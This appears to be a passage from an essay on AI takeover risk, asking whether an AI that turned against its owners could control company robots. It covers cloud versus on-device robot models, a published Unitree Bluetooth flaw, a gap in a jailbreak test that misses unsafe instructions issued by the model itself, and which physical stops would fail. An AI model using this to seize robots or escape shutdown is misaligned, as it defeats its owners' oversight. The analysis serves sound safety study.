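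Another reader thought advanced chips could become the main bottleneck to fast growth. Binder replied that chipmaking is too small a part of the economy for that, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He may be right about growth over many years, but a small industry can still delay everything that depends on it, particularly if only one company can make a machine it needs.

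Lee's example of a mine in Chile also matters more for growth than for survival. A population of 100,000 GPUs could probably get its copper from abandoned buildings and cables for a very long time, while an economy that doubled every year would need new mines almost at once. Supply chains that span many countries are thus a serious obstacle to growth, but a small AI population might avoid much of the problem by using scrap and stockpiles. It would still need to make the high-purity chemicals that fabs use, because many of them don't keep for years.

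### Would company robots serve an AI that turned against its owners?

Robots can help an AI survive without human workers only if the AI can control them. In AI 2027, it can, because governments put it in charge of the factories. Without that authority, an AI acting against its owners would need to control robots that belong to many companies.

Control over a robot depends heavily on where its control model runs. Google could presumably stop the robots that use Gemini Robotics 2.5 by ending the model's cloud service, but the same central control would be useful to an AI that had taken over Google's servers.

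Switching off a server won't stop a robot whose model runs on board. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs this way, and Figure says its Helix model does too. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Xiaomi's robot model are free to download, so their developers can't withdraw copies that other people already have. An AI would still have to get its own instructions or software onto each robot, usually through the robot maker's or owner's update system.

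In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1. It let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Some companies also build in remote control deliberately. 1X, for example, lets its staff steer a household NEO through difficult chores if the owner agrees. Neither case involved an AI taking control, but both show that people other than the owner can sometimes control a humanoid.

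If a future model in Gemini 4 Argon's supervising role turned against its owners, it might not need to hack into the robots, because it would already be giving them instructions. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test wouldn't detect this, because it measures whether the model refuses unsafe requests from people, not whether the model itself issues unsafe instructions.

Owners have physical ways to stop a robot too. Most of the humanoids compared earlier run for two to five hours on a charge, so cutting power to the chargers would stop a fleet within hours, unless the robots had spare batteries or another source of power. Industrial robots also have emergency stop buttons, but these only help if somebody can safely reach them. These safeguards get weaker as people leave the site, and an unattended factory would have very few of them if the same AI ran the robots, the updates and the power supply.
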